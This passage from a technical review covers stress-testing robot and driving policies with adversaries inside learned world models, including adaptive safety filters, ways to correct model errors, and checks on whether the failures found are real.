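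### Letting the observed error set the limit

Cao and Bansal's solution is to measure the model's error while the robot is running and use it to decide how far an adversary may search. At each step, the world model predicts a latent state ẑ_t. The program then computes the latent state z_t with the help of the new camera image and records the distance between them, e_t. For the next step, it searches a ball around the new prediction:

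$$\bar V=\min_{z} V(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le\min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})$$

V is a learned safety value that is negative when the robot can no longer avoid failure. V̄ is the lowest V in the ball, found by the same kind of downhill search that Herremans and colleagues use in their planner. If V̄ is too low, a safety policy takes over from the robot's usual policy.

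The radius q_{t+1} is a quantile of the errors so far. It covers roughly a share 1 − α_{t+1} of them, and the program adjusts that share after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded q_t and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of such misses, and λ controls the speed of adjustment. The experiments used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. With these values, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the search, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row at the start would bring α_t from 0.2 to zero. q would then be infinite, and only the cap q_max would limit the search.

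The cap is calculated from held-out trajectories with the method Seo and colleagues used for their cutoff. In the simulated-arm experiment, the program found, for each trajectory, the error that 90% of steps stayed below, then chose a cap high enough to cover that error for 95% of trajectories. With 100 trajectories, the cap was 2.0. The filter starts with the radius at the cap because it has no errors to learn from yet. A larger cap protects against larger errors but also lets the search reach latent states with no physical meaning.

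In the car test, the observed error rose sharply as the car entered the slippery zone. The ball grew, V̄ fell, and the safety policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

### What the guarantee covers

The method has a coverage guarantee. Over T steps,

$$\Pr\!\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\{e_t>\min(q_t,q_{\max})\}\ \le\ \alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}\right]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$$

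The sum counts the steps on which the error was larger than the radius. α_traj is the share of a trajectory's steps on which the error may exceed the radius, and α_cal is the share of trajectories allowed to break that rule. For the simulated arm, α_traj was 0.1 and α_cal was 0.05.

The proof uses the fact that an error larger than the smaller of the two radii, q_t and q_max, must exceed at least one of them. The update rule limits how often errors exceed q_t for any data, because each miss lowers α_t and a long run of misses makes q_t infinite. Calibration limits how often errors exceed q_max, but only if the new trajectory is exchangeable with the held-out ones. The sum of these two limits bounds how often errors exceed the smaller radius.

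With the arm's settings, the last term in the bound is 17/T, so the guarantee allows errors outside the ball on up to 47% of steps over 100 steps and 32% over 1,000. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can break exchangeability if its recovery actions don't appear in the calibration data. A slippery zone missing from those data also breaks it, and the method is meant to handle changes like that. Once errors exceed the cap, the ball no longer contains the true state, however much α_t adapts.

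Even when the ball contains the true state, the robot may not be safe. The program learned V inside the same faulty world model, so V may be too high at the true state and every state around it.

### Tests on a robot arm

In the simulated test, a Franka arm had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, of which 1,286 were failures. They compared their filter with UNISafe, ACoFi and LatentSafe, which doesn't adapt. They tested first under the training conditions, then made the model's errors worse by changing its time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or by giving it images up to four steps old.

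Under the training conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. With the added errors, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often left the task unfinished because the disagreement score kept crossing the cutoff. Each time, the safety policy took over, and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks disagreed more often here than in the car test because the arm's images, actions and contacts were more varied.

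UNISafe therefore reacted too little to the car's changed speed and too much to the arm's ordinary variety, although both cutoffs were calibrated. Cao and Bansal's filter doesn't treat an unfamiliar state as a failure in itself. If the model's predictions there turn out to be accurate, the ball can shrink and the arm can carry on. Their filter also left more attempts unfinished under the added errors, because the arm's usual policy had not learned to resume after an intervention. They argue that an unfinished attempt is less serious than a toppled vase, since the robot can try again.

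In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers recorded 20 successful and 20 failed attempts in each of three conditions: ordinary throws, throws with a sudden jerk, and throws where the world model received images that were ten steps (about two thirds of a second) old. They replayed all 120 attempts through each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

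All four filters rescued many of the failed ordinary throws. On the jerked throws, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while the new filter and UNISafe both rescued many, since the jerk was an unfamiliar action. With old images, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. UNISafe had gotten stuck in the simulation but could not do so here because the arm was replaying recorded actions, so this test doesn't show whether it would stall on real hardware. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step and the others about 18, all within the 67 milliseconds available.

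The method needs a new camera image at every step to measure the error, and a purely imagined rollout has none. A planner that replans from the real state at each step, like that of Herremans and colleagues, could set its radius from recent errors, but those would be one-step errors, and the planner looks up to 40 steps ahead on the Hopper. If training happens entirely inside the model, the designer can only measure errors on existing recordings, which don't show how wrong the model is in conditions nobody recorded. After its cautious start, the method also widens the search only once the model has made an error, which is too late if the first large error occurs during the accident itself.

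### Hazards missing from the recordings

An adversary confined to familiar states can't use a real hazard that never appears in the data. This objection is serious because the worst events are often the rarest. According to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), collisions and near misses are "exceedingly sparse" in driving logs. Wang and colleagues note that a dataset covers only the environments its recorders visited and the actions they took, and that existing coverage research doesn't show that any particular dataset includes rare hazards. A rare event and an impossible one can look equally unfamiliar to a detector trained on such data. A policy may then pass every test by a confined adversary and still fail in its first real emergency.

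*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that driving data contains few crashes because the people who record it usually resolve a dangerous situation before it becomes one. A model trained on these recordings therefore learns that dangerous situations almost always end safely. The researchers had models predict what would happen in 100 videos of real accidents, starting half a second before the collision. Vista, the model that StressDream could not steer into a crash, predicted a collision in 9% of the scenes, and a similar model called GEM did so in 12%. In many of the other predictions, the car carrying the camera slowed down or left the path the researchers had specified, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

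The best reply to the objection is to make the hazards familiar by adding them to the training data. The same researchers trained a new model on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from accident videos, 6,194 of which showed crashes. The model predicted a collision in 86% of the accident scenes. It also wrongly predicted a collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the same accident videos, so it had not simply learned to associate that kind of footage with crashes. On ordinary driving data, its false collision rate was at most 1%.

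The new model also led to better decisions. In tests with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, the researchers used each model to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy started to cross, the new model led to braking at all 30 decision points, while Vista led to braking at only nine. Before the crossing, the new model led to unnecessary braking at three of 30 points and Vista at none. There were only six trials, all on a controlled route at low speed.

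The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the crashes, because the new model also trained on uneventful clips from the accident videos. A version trained without the crash clips would show how much they contributed. About 40% of the training clips showed crashes, a far higher rate than on real roads, so the model's predictions can't be used to estimate how likely a crash is. If an adversary is penalized for making rare events happen, this training may make its penalty for a crash too small.

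Hazards can also come from failures that drivers stage in advance, which *SAFER* (2026) pairs with an expert's notes on what the drivers should have done before each mistake. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) build test cases from incident reports and safety manuals, and find that video world models often understate or leave out signs of danger and severe consequences. Their cases test a model's predictions of danger, but an engineer could use the same reports to decide which hazards to record or stage.

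This reply works only for hazards that someone has recorded, staged or described. Generating the rest artificially brings back the original problem, because steering a generator towards danger can produce physically implausible scenes, as *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* warns. For hazards that nobody foresaw, a designer has to choose between an adversary that probably can't find them and one that also finds impossible events. A loose limit on the adversary makes sense in a stress test, where a missed hazard may do far more harm than a false failure. In training, false failures can lower performance unnoticed, so the case for a strict limit is stronger.

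## Correcting the model instead of confining the adversary

Limiting the adversary doesn't correct the model's errors. An engineer can instead use the states the adversary reaches to find where the model needs work. If the adversary tips an imagined Hopper into a deep lean and the model predicts that it will spring upright, the engineer can find out what a leaning Hopper really does and train the model on that behavior.

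For some of these states, such as a Hopper with its foot below the floor, no recording or simulator can supply the next state. One round of correction also won't make a model safe to search, because a model that still ranks some policies wrongly remains exploitable. The natural test is to run the optimiser again on the corrected model and compare what it finds with reality. Some of the studies below don't run this test, and those that do mostly use a planner or policy that seeks high returns.

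### Training on perturbed states

The least demanding correction uses only the existing recordings. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) applies it to DINO-WM, the world model that predicts image features. The planner starts from random actions, predicts where they lead, and uses the gradient to adjust them so that they end nearer the goal. In doing so, it feeds the model states and actions unlike those in the recordings.

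To prepare the model for this, they take a recorded latent state z, action a and next latent state z′, and train the model f to minimise

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{|\delta_z|\le\epsilon_z,\ |\delta_a|\le\epsilon_a}\big\lVert f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\ a+\delta_a)-z'\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The limits ε apply to each entry separately. This adversary tries to increase the model's prediction error without considering the policy's return, whereas RAMBO retrains the model to make the policy do badly. The adversary starts from a random perturbation and takes a single gradient step, moving every entry by 1.25ε in whichever direction increases the error, then clips the result to the limits. Taking several smaller steps required more computation and improved planning by about the same amount.

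The target z′ is the state that followed the original state and action, and it stays the same after the perturbation. Whether this is physically right depends on the perturbation. A DINO-WM state has about 75,000 entries, and most ways of changing them produce a state that matches no possible image. Such a state has no true next state, so using the recorded one as the target is reasonable. But if the perturbation matches a real difference, such as a block one centimetre further left, the block would also end up further left, and the target is wrong. The target is also wrong if the perturbation turns the action into a harder push, which should move the block further.

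A toy example suggests that the wrong target may do little harm. Suppose the next position equals the current position plus the push, and a model predicts it as the push plus k times the current position. The recorded positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the positions, without changing the targets, lowers the best k from 1 to 0.8. A worst-case perturbation of up to 0.5 leaves the best k at 1, as does any limit below about 0.8, because lowering k would create more error across the recorded positions than it would remove from the perturbations.

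A large neural network is less constrained than this toy model. Where recordings are sparse, it can give the same prediction for everything near one recorded state, then jump to another prediction near the next. Small pushes from an adversary would then have little effect on the prediction, even realistic ones such as the effect of a heavier torso. A stress test could pass because training had made the model insensitive to the disturbance. Parthasarathy and colleagues found the method stable for perturbations of up to half a standard deviation in the latent state and one standard deviation in the action, but they judged this by planning success, which doesn't measure whether realistic disturbances still have their proper effect.

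### Training on true outcomes

Parthasarathy and colleagues also tried a correction whose training targets are always right. The planner finds a sequence of actions in the model, a simulator runs those actions, and the program adds the resulting true states to the training data. This method needs a simulator, which took 25 to 150 times as long as the model to run 25 steps.

They tested both corrections on three tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving a ball through a maze, and passing through a door between two rooms. The table gives success rates for a gradient planner that uses the Adam optimiser.

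| Task | Original model | Trained on perturbed states | Trained on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, planning once | 54% | 82% | 52% |
| Block, replanning | 76% | 92% | 76% |
| Maze, planning once | 24% | 70% | 14% |
| Maze, replanning | 68% | 94% | 88% |
| Two rooms, planning once | 10% | 34% | 18% |
| Two rooms, replanning | 80% | 94% | 80% |

Training on true outcomes from the simulator gave a large gain in only one row, although the targets were correct. Having less data may explain part of this. The simulator method used 6,000 trajectories for the block and 500 for the maze, while the perturbation method used all the recordings, more than three times as many. But on the two-room task both methods used 1,920, and the perturbation method still did better.

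A more likely reason is that perturbations also smooth the model's response to actions, which makes it easier for a gradient planner to find a good plan. The gains were smaller for a planner that samples many plans instead of using gradients. With replanning, its success rate stayed at 92% on the block task and rose from 90% to 98% in the maze and from 82% to 94% in the two rooms. Its results got worse on another task, in which a robot arm pushes particles. So the improvement in the table probably overstates how many of the model's errors the perturbations removed.

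The planner searched each corrected model afresh, and the simulator evaluated its plans, so this tests the corrections against renewed optimisation. On the block task, the original model made larger errors on the planner's trajectories than on recorded ones, and both corrections reversed this. However, an adversary that lowers the return would drive the model into different states, and might find errors there that the planner was unlikely to reach.

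An adversary's discoveries are also harder to check in a simulator than a planner's. A planner changes only the actions, which the simulator can replay. If an adversary has shifted the state, the engineer must set the simulator to the shifted state, and a real robot usually can't be put in mid-air with chosen joint speeds. Corrections of this kind therefore work better for an adversary that chooses actions or physical settings, such as torso weight, than for one that edits the state directly.

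Robotics researchers have begun to repeat the correction throughout training, often for vision-language-action policies like π0.5, which StressDream helped to improve. *VLAW* (2026) attributes over-optimistic world models to recordings in which most attempts succeed, so it retrains the world model on the policy's own real attempts, including failures, along with some older data. *WoVR* (2026) collects a limited set of new attempts after the first stage of policy training, and *Rollback* (2026) keeps updating the world model because an improving policy drifts towards states with little data. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes several such loops, including one that uses the policy's failures to refine the simulator.

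Repeating the process tests each correction, since every round of policy training is another search for errors in the corrected model. Amigo and colleagues relied on this when they ran seven rounds on their humanoid robot. Each round requires time on a real robot, and some attempts are bound to fail.

### Asking people which prediction looks real

People can often see that a prediction is wrong without knowing what the right one would be. RENEW, the method by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, relies on this to correct a model without new recordings. An annotator sees two imagined transitions and picks the more physically realistic one. The question must be about realism, because an annotator asked which rollout does the task better might choose one that takes a shortcut through a wall.

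The method adapts a technique for learning reward functions from human preferences. In place of a reward, it uses the probability the dynamics model gives to each transition. For two single transitions A and B, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{p_\theta(A)}{p_\theta(A)+p_\theta(B)}$$

where p_θ is the probability of the next state given the state and action. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance to a move through a wall and a 20% chance to stopping at the wall. It then predicts that the annotator will choose the stop with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%. When the annotator does choose it, training makes the stop more likely relative to the move through the wall. If both options are wrong, the less absurd one gains probability, so the method depends on the model sometimes proposing a correct transition.

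RENEW concentrates its queries where three networks disagree. It picks uncertain starting states more often, tries random actions, and samples a few next states for comparison. After each round of training, it measures the disagreement again and shifts its queries to the states that are still uncertain. The researchers tested this on mazes, using 1,600 labels after training each network on 500 recorded transitions. The table gives the share of transitions the model predicted correctly.

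| Maze | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Random questions can make a model worse. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 labels from random questions raised the error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on inaccurate imagined transitions overwrites what the model had already learned correctly.

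A program, not human annotators, supplied the labels in these experiments. It measured which prediction was closer to the true next state, so the tests used information the method is meant to do without. Human annotators would make mistakes and would catch only obvious errors. They could reject a Hopper whose foot passes through the floor but probably not one that falls 10% too fast.

Labels also carry little information. Models trained from scratch needed around a million labels to do as well as models trained on 1,000 real transitions. Continuous states add a difficulty, because two samples from the same bell curve often look almost equally plausible. On two simple continuous control tasks, with two options per question, RENEW ended with larger errors than choosing questions at random did.

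Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured accuracy and disagreement but didn't optimise a policy against the corrected model. Even the best result in the table, 97.2% accuracy, means five or six wrong predictions in a maze with 200 possible moves, and a planner can exploit the model if just one of them opens a useful gap in a wall.

### Finding the data the model lacks

A world model hallucinates when it imagines a future that looks realistic but differs from what would actually happen. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and traced its hallucinations to different parts of the model. The network that compresses images may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. The dynamics network may ignore the action and predict whatever usually happens next. Over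 a longer rollout, the model may invent an event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

They argue that all of these failures come from sparse data and can be predicted from the model itself. Their main score turns a predicted latent state into an image, compresses the image back into a latent state, and measures how far that state is from the original prediction. Two other scores measure how much the prediction changes during the last denoising steps and how much it varies with the starting noise. All three are divided by the amount of motion in the scene, because more motion raises them. Over 9,000 held-out clips, each score had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the rollout.

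The amount of motion may explain some of that success. The scores identified rollouts that were no better than repeating the last frame with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94, but the amount of motion alone reached 0.93. The scores had a clearer advantage at detecting ignored actions, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for motion. Variation with the starting noise is also hard to interpret in a random environment. It would be high for a dropped bag that may or may not spill, even if the model were accurate.

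Hansen and Wang then used the main score to decide what to record. The program tries many action sequences in the model, then runs the highest-scoring one in the real simulator for 16 steps before choosing again. They collected 50 episodes for each of ten new tasks this way, and 50 by each of several other methods. They trained each model further, then had a planner use it to perform the tasks. The planner's score runs from 0 to 1, and acting at random earns 0.118.

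| Recordings added | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No movement | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with the highest hallucination score | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these | 0.390 |

Data chosen using the hallucination score, without an expert, closed a little over half the gap between adding no data and adding expert recordings. But the planner had only three attempts per task, so a difference of 0.05 is not firm evidence.

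Before the correction, the model's predictions were far worse than repeating the last frame. Training on recordings of random actions made them better than that baseline, but the planner did worse than before. Random actions seldom reach a goal, so the model may have learned little about the states on the way there. A correction can therefore improve a model's average accuracy and still make it worse for planning.

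A model can sometimes be improved without collecting new data. Hansen and Wang also rebalanced the existing recordings, in which the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Giving every task an equal share reduced all three hallucination scores and improved rollouts slightly. However, they compared the result with the base model, which had trained for fewer steps, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

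In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues add five small networks to the Dreamer agent and use their disagreement both to guide data collection and to filter out unreliable rollouts. The agent gets a bonus reward for disagreement, which sends it to uncertain places. The filter flags a step if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that depth, and it keeps a rollout out of policy training if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged.

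In the driving simulator CARLA, the bonus and the filter each improved on the original Dreamer, and combining them worked best. After 100,000 steps, the combined method earned a reward of 476 and drove 502 metres, compared with 375 and 391 metres for Dreamer. Its crashes were more severe in total (3,064 against 2,449), but about equally severe per metre driven. The correction was tested under continual optimisation, because the agent trained against the changing model throughout, but again there was no adversary.

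Liu and colleagues compare each step with others at the same depth because disagreement rose steadily along imagined rollouts in all four of their test environments. *Biased Dreams* reported nearly the opposite for the same family of agents, with disagreement staying low as errors grew. This may be because one ensemble predicted the features of the next image and the other predicted the next latent state. Engineers who plan to rely on disagreement should check which pattern their model follows.

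### Correcting predictions without retraining

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, leave the world model as it is and adjust its predictions as they appear. They train a separate network on real transitions after adding noise to the next state. The network learns s(ẑ | z), the direction in which a predicted state ẑ should move to become a more plausible successor to z. The basic correction is

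$$\hat z\ \leftarrow\ \hat z+\eta\,\sigma^2\,s(\hat z\mid z)$$

where σ is the noise level and η the step size. A small extra term keeps the result close to the original prediction. The length of s also serves as a detector, and its separate parts show which patches of the image look wrong.

This method needs only the second network and about 500 recorded trajectories to train it, with no simulator, new recordings or annotators. Alrasheed and colleagues tested it on DINO-WM in a two-room task and a maze. As a detector, the method had AUCs of 0.80 in the two rooms and 0.69 in the maze, and it located the faulty patches well in both. The correction was much weaker, improving nearly every prediction but reducing the average error by only 6.4% in the two rooms and 3.0% in the maze. When they applied it at every step of a rollout in the two rooms, the error reduction shrank from 8.2% at the first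 step to 3.5% at the ninth.

The method can correct only the part of an error that makes a state implausible. If the model predicts that a ball is inside a wall, the network can move it out. But the network can't correct a prediction that puts the ball in the wrong corridor, because that is still a plausible picture of the maze and contains no information about which corridor is right.

The network doesn't use the action, though the action might have helped. Alrasheed and colleagues did test whether the planned action could explain each predicted transition, but this check detected errors no better than chance (AUC 0.49). Tian and colleagues had found the same kind of check very useful, perhaps because they applied it to plans that a long search had selected, while Alrasheed and colleagues used recorded actions that nobody had optimised.

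Alrasheed and colleagues leave the effect on a controller to future work, and they didn't attack the corrected predictions. The world model and the correcting network together form another learned model, so an adversary could search both for errors. Applying the correction after each of the adversary's pushes might be more promising, since it would pull the state back towards plausible ones while leaving realistic changes mostly alone. But the correction removed little error in these tests, so it would probably have to be much stronger to stop a determined search.

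### When to repair and when to restrict

Correcting the model makes sense when the adversary has reached a state that could occur in reality and someone can find out what happens next. In a simulator, this may take seconds. On a robot, it may take a few dozen trials, which is worthwhile if the policy is likely to visit such states in use. Restricting the adversary would only hide the model's error until the policy encountered it after deployment.

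Confining the adversary is better than correcting the model for impossible states, which have no true outcome to learn from, and for situations where observing the outcome would mean crashing a car. It can also be quick to apply. The planner in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) optimises imagined states along with actions, and the researchers found that it could exploit the model's erratic response to small changes in the state. They blocked the gradient through the state inputs and kept the gradient through the actions, without retraining the model.

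Neither choice helps much with an error that no score detects. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, disagreement between the networks barely changed, so a program that collects data where its networks disagree would not favor that zone. Only real outcomes reveal such an error, so some of the new recordings should cover ordinary operation and conditions the engineers expect to change.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that most projects will need to both correct the model and confine the adversary. Retraining the model also changes the detector's scores, so the engineer has to recalibrate the cutoff before rerunning the adversary. If, after several rounds of correction, the adversary's worst cases still disagree with reality as badly as they did at the start, further repair is probably not worth the effort, and a tighter limit on the adversary is the safer option.

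## Checking that the adversary found a real weakness

A failure that the adversary finds is only a prediction of the learned model. The strongest check is to reproduce it outside the model, so engineers should try that first. The other checks help explain why a failure doesn't reproduce, and provide some evidence about failures too dangerous to reproduce.

### Replaying the failure

Suppose the adversary makes an imagined Hopper fall by perturbing its state at every step. An engineer can't apply those perturbations to a real robot and has to look for a physical cause with a similar effect, such as a heavier torso or a shove. If no realistic mass, friction or force produces a similar fall in a trusted simulator, the failure is probably due to an error in the learned model.

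If a physical cause exists, the engineer should test it in two ways. Replaying the recorded actions shows whether the model predicted their consequences correctly. Letting the policy choose its own actions shows whether it still fails when it can react to what actually happens. If a Hopper falls when it repeats the recorded torques but stays up when the policy can respond, the policy doesn't have the weakness that the adversary seemed to find.

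One run of each kind isn't enough. A failure that happens 20% of the time has an 11% chance of never appearing in ten runs. Engineers should also finalize the list of failures before measuring how often they occur, then use fresh random seeds. Otherwise, failures that happened by luck during the search will look more common than they are. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took this precaution when testing how well seven video world models reproduce the failures of robot policies. It also extended 3,500 imagined episodes that had failed by running out of time, and only 17 then succeeded.

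The robot should fail in the way the model predicted. In one of the benchmark's examples, a robot picks up a cloth and drops it, but in the world model it tries to grasp the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, but the imagined one would lead an engineer to work on how the policy chooses its target when the real problem is its grip. In another task, arranging blocks by size, the policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing a block in 16%. In one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%.

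Engineers can sometimes use props to check a dangerous failure on a real robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) edited camera images to add hazards, then ran a policy inside a version of the Veo video generator. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors first. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This shows that such a search can find real hazards, but the team didn't report what fraction of the simulated failures also occurred on the real robot, so the examples don't show how many were false alarms.

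### Comparing predicted and actual returns

Comparing returns can reveal errors that a count of successes and failures misses. The engineer adds up the predicted rewards along the adversary's rollout and compares the total with the return under the matching physical disturbance. If the predicted return is much lower, the model overestimates the harm. The comparison has to use the adversary's own rollouts, not ordinary ones.

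*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compares predicted and actual returns for a planner that adjusts its actions to raise the predicted return, and so could exploit the model. When the task was to swing a two-link pendulum upright, the difference was small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the planner's short horizon and frequent replanning helped. This is a good result, but it covers only one task, and the planner was searching for high returns, whereas an adversary searches for low ones.

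Their tests on a simulated running dog are less reassuring for adversaries. Episodes with lower returns tended to have larger value-function errors, with a rank correlation of −0.59 under the new planner and −0.74 when the policy acted alone. Because an adversary looks for low returns, it may favor episodes where the value estimates are worst.

Disagreement between value functions also tracked low returns (−0.80 with the planner) more closely than it tracked value errors (0.46). A limit that relied on this disagreement could therefore exclude real failures along with false ones.

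### How closely imagined outcomes match real ones

The Gemini team checked Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. People judged whether each eight-second simulated episode succeeded. Veo ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

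The team also tested four changes to the scene: a new background, a small toy as a distraction, a large one, and an unfamiliar object to handle. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across the four changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate at least that well about 7% of the time, so this result alone is only suggestive. The team also measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation:

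$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{the model orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

R_i is the real success rate under change i, and n is the number of changes. For each change, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any change that the model ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all n changes. The result was 0.06, or six percentage points, so the model misranked only changes of similar difficulty.

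More recent studies report even closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found 0.983 for six policies tested in 90 sessions each. But in the main simulator tests by Zhang and colleagues, the correlations for the seven models ranged from −0.307 to 0.597. When they reran the same policies in the simulator itself, the two sets of runs correlated at 0.942, so chance explains little of the models' lower correlations.

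Part of the difference may come from how the studies combine their data. Zhang and colleagues compared five policies within each task and then averaged over 20 tasks, while the other two studies gave each policy a single score across many situations. Errors in individual situations can cancel out in an overall score, but a stress test depends on getting each situation right. Even the model with the 0.597 correlation had a correlation of just 0.052 when comparing where policies fail, which makes it almost useless for that purpose.

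The direction of the error matters too, because a stress test will miss failures if the model overestimates success and produce false alarms if it underestimates success. Veo underestimated success, but *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two other world models overestimated it, especially for weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar bias and traced it to videos in which a failed grasp turns into a success.

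Good agreement on ordinary policies doesn't guarantee it under attack. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that optimising against a world model can reveal errors that passive testing misses. It recommends testing models under such optimisation and measuring how often they predict impossible events, such as objects that vanish or pass through each other.

### Removing the limit and the adversary

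Engineers should repeat the test without the adversary, without the limit, and without either. If the policy still fails without the adversary, the adversary didn't cause the failure. The policy may fail under ordinary conditions, or the model may be wrong even without any pushes.

Removing the limit should increase the number of imagined failures. The engineer can then replay a sample of the additional ones. If few of them reproduce, the limit is excluding mostly false failures. If they reproduce as often as the failures found with the limit in place, the limit is too strict and hides real weaknesses. If the number of failures hardly changes, the limit may be so loose that it never takes effect.

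Measuring the real performance of a planner or a trained policy is a more direct check. For example, when Herremans and colleagues ran their Reacher planner without its threshold, it did worse than the original policy.

### Changing the push size and the threshold together

We learn little from testing a single push size. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that overly strong attacks can make a task unsolvable, while weak ones fail to make a policy robust. But varying only the size can mislead, because larger pushes also make more rollouts cross the detector's threshold. In these invented results for a Hopper, a rollout counts as a failure only if the robot falls before the program ends the rollout.

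| Push size | Rollouts cut short | Failures among all rollouts | Failures among full-length rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.06 | 80% | 6% | 30% |

Most of the rollouts with large pushes ended before the robot could fall, so when all rollouts are counted, the policy seems to cope better with large pushes than with medium ones. The last column is more informative but still not a fair sample, because it includes only rollouts that stayed familiar. The engineer should repeat the table at several thresholds.

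A failure that appears at many thresholds is more credible than one that appears only when the threshold is loose. A sudden jump in failures as the pushes grow isn't suspicious in itself, because real policies can fail abruptly. In one simulator test by Zhang and colleagues, rotating a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

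This was part of a wider pattern. Across 60 pairs of similar scenes and seven models, 95.2% of the predictions understated how much the success rate changed. These 420 predictions aren't independent, because the models share the same scenes. Even so, a gradual decline inside a model can't rule out a sudden one in reality, so engineers should also test a few push sizes outside the model.

### Changes the adversary never made

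A policy trained on the adversary's findings should also be tested on disturbances the adversary never used. For a Hopper trained against pushes to its state, these might include a heavier torso, a slippery floor and delayed motors. The result is bad if the policy resists the pushes but does no better than before under these changes. Lower returns in the unchanged environment are another warning sign, since they suggest the policy has become too cautious.

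These tests should run in a trusted simulator or on hardware. They should cover several kinds of change, because an engineer who tested only one could easily trust the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues checked how often each world model correctly predicted which of two similar scenes was harder. Ctrl-World, the robot-arm model that StressDream also used, was right for 75.8% of changes in an object's size but only 35.9% of changes in its orientation. Another model did better on orientation (59.0%) than on size (42.4%).

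### Why finding more failures can be worse

Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 plans, of which 50 can really fail, and the adversary flags 45 of those. If it also wrongly flags 30% of the 950 safe plans, it raises 285 false alarms, and only 45 of its 330 alarms (14%) are real. If it wrongly flags 4% of the safe plans, it raises 38 false alarms, and 45 of its 83 alarms (54%) are real.

The adversary with 330 alarms found as many real failures as the one with 83, but it requires about seven replays for each real failure instead of two. An adversary that flagged every plan as unsafe would raise the most alarms, and only 5% of them would be real. More alarms are therefore no evidence of a better adversary. In the car experiment of Seo and colleagues, for example, StressDream flagged many safe plans as unsafe when run without its plausibility terms.

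In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

where p is the share of plans that can fail, t is the share of those that the adversary exposes, and f is the share of safe plans that it wrongly condemns. The result depends heavily on p. If only 5 plans in 1,000 can fail, an adversary that exposes 90% of them and condemns 4% of the safe plans is right about only 10% of its alarms. The same adversary therefore looks less reliable as the policy improves.

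Replaying the alarms doesn't show how many failures the adversary missed. To estimate that number, the engineer also has to run some of the plans that passed. In the example with 83 alarms, 917 plans passed and five of them can fail. Even if those five failed on every run, a random sample of 100 passed plans would have a 56% chance of including none of them.

### What to report

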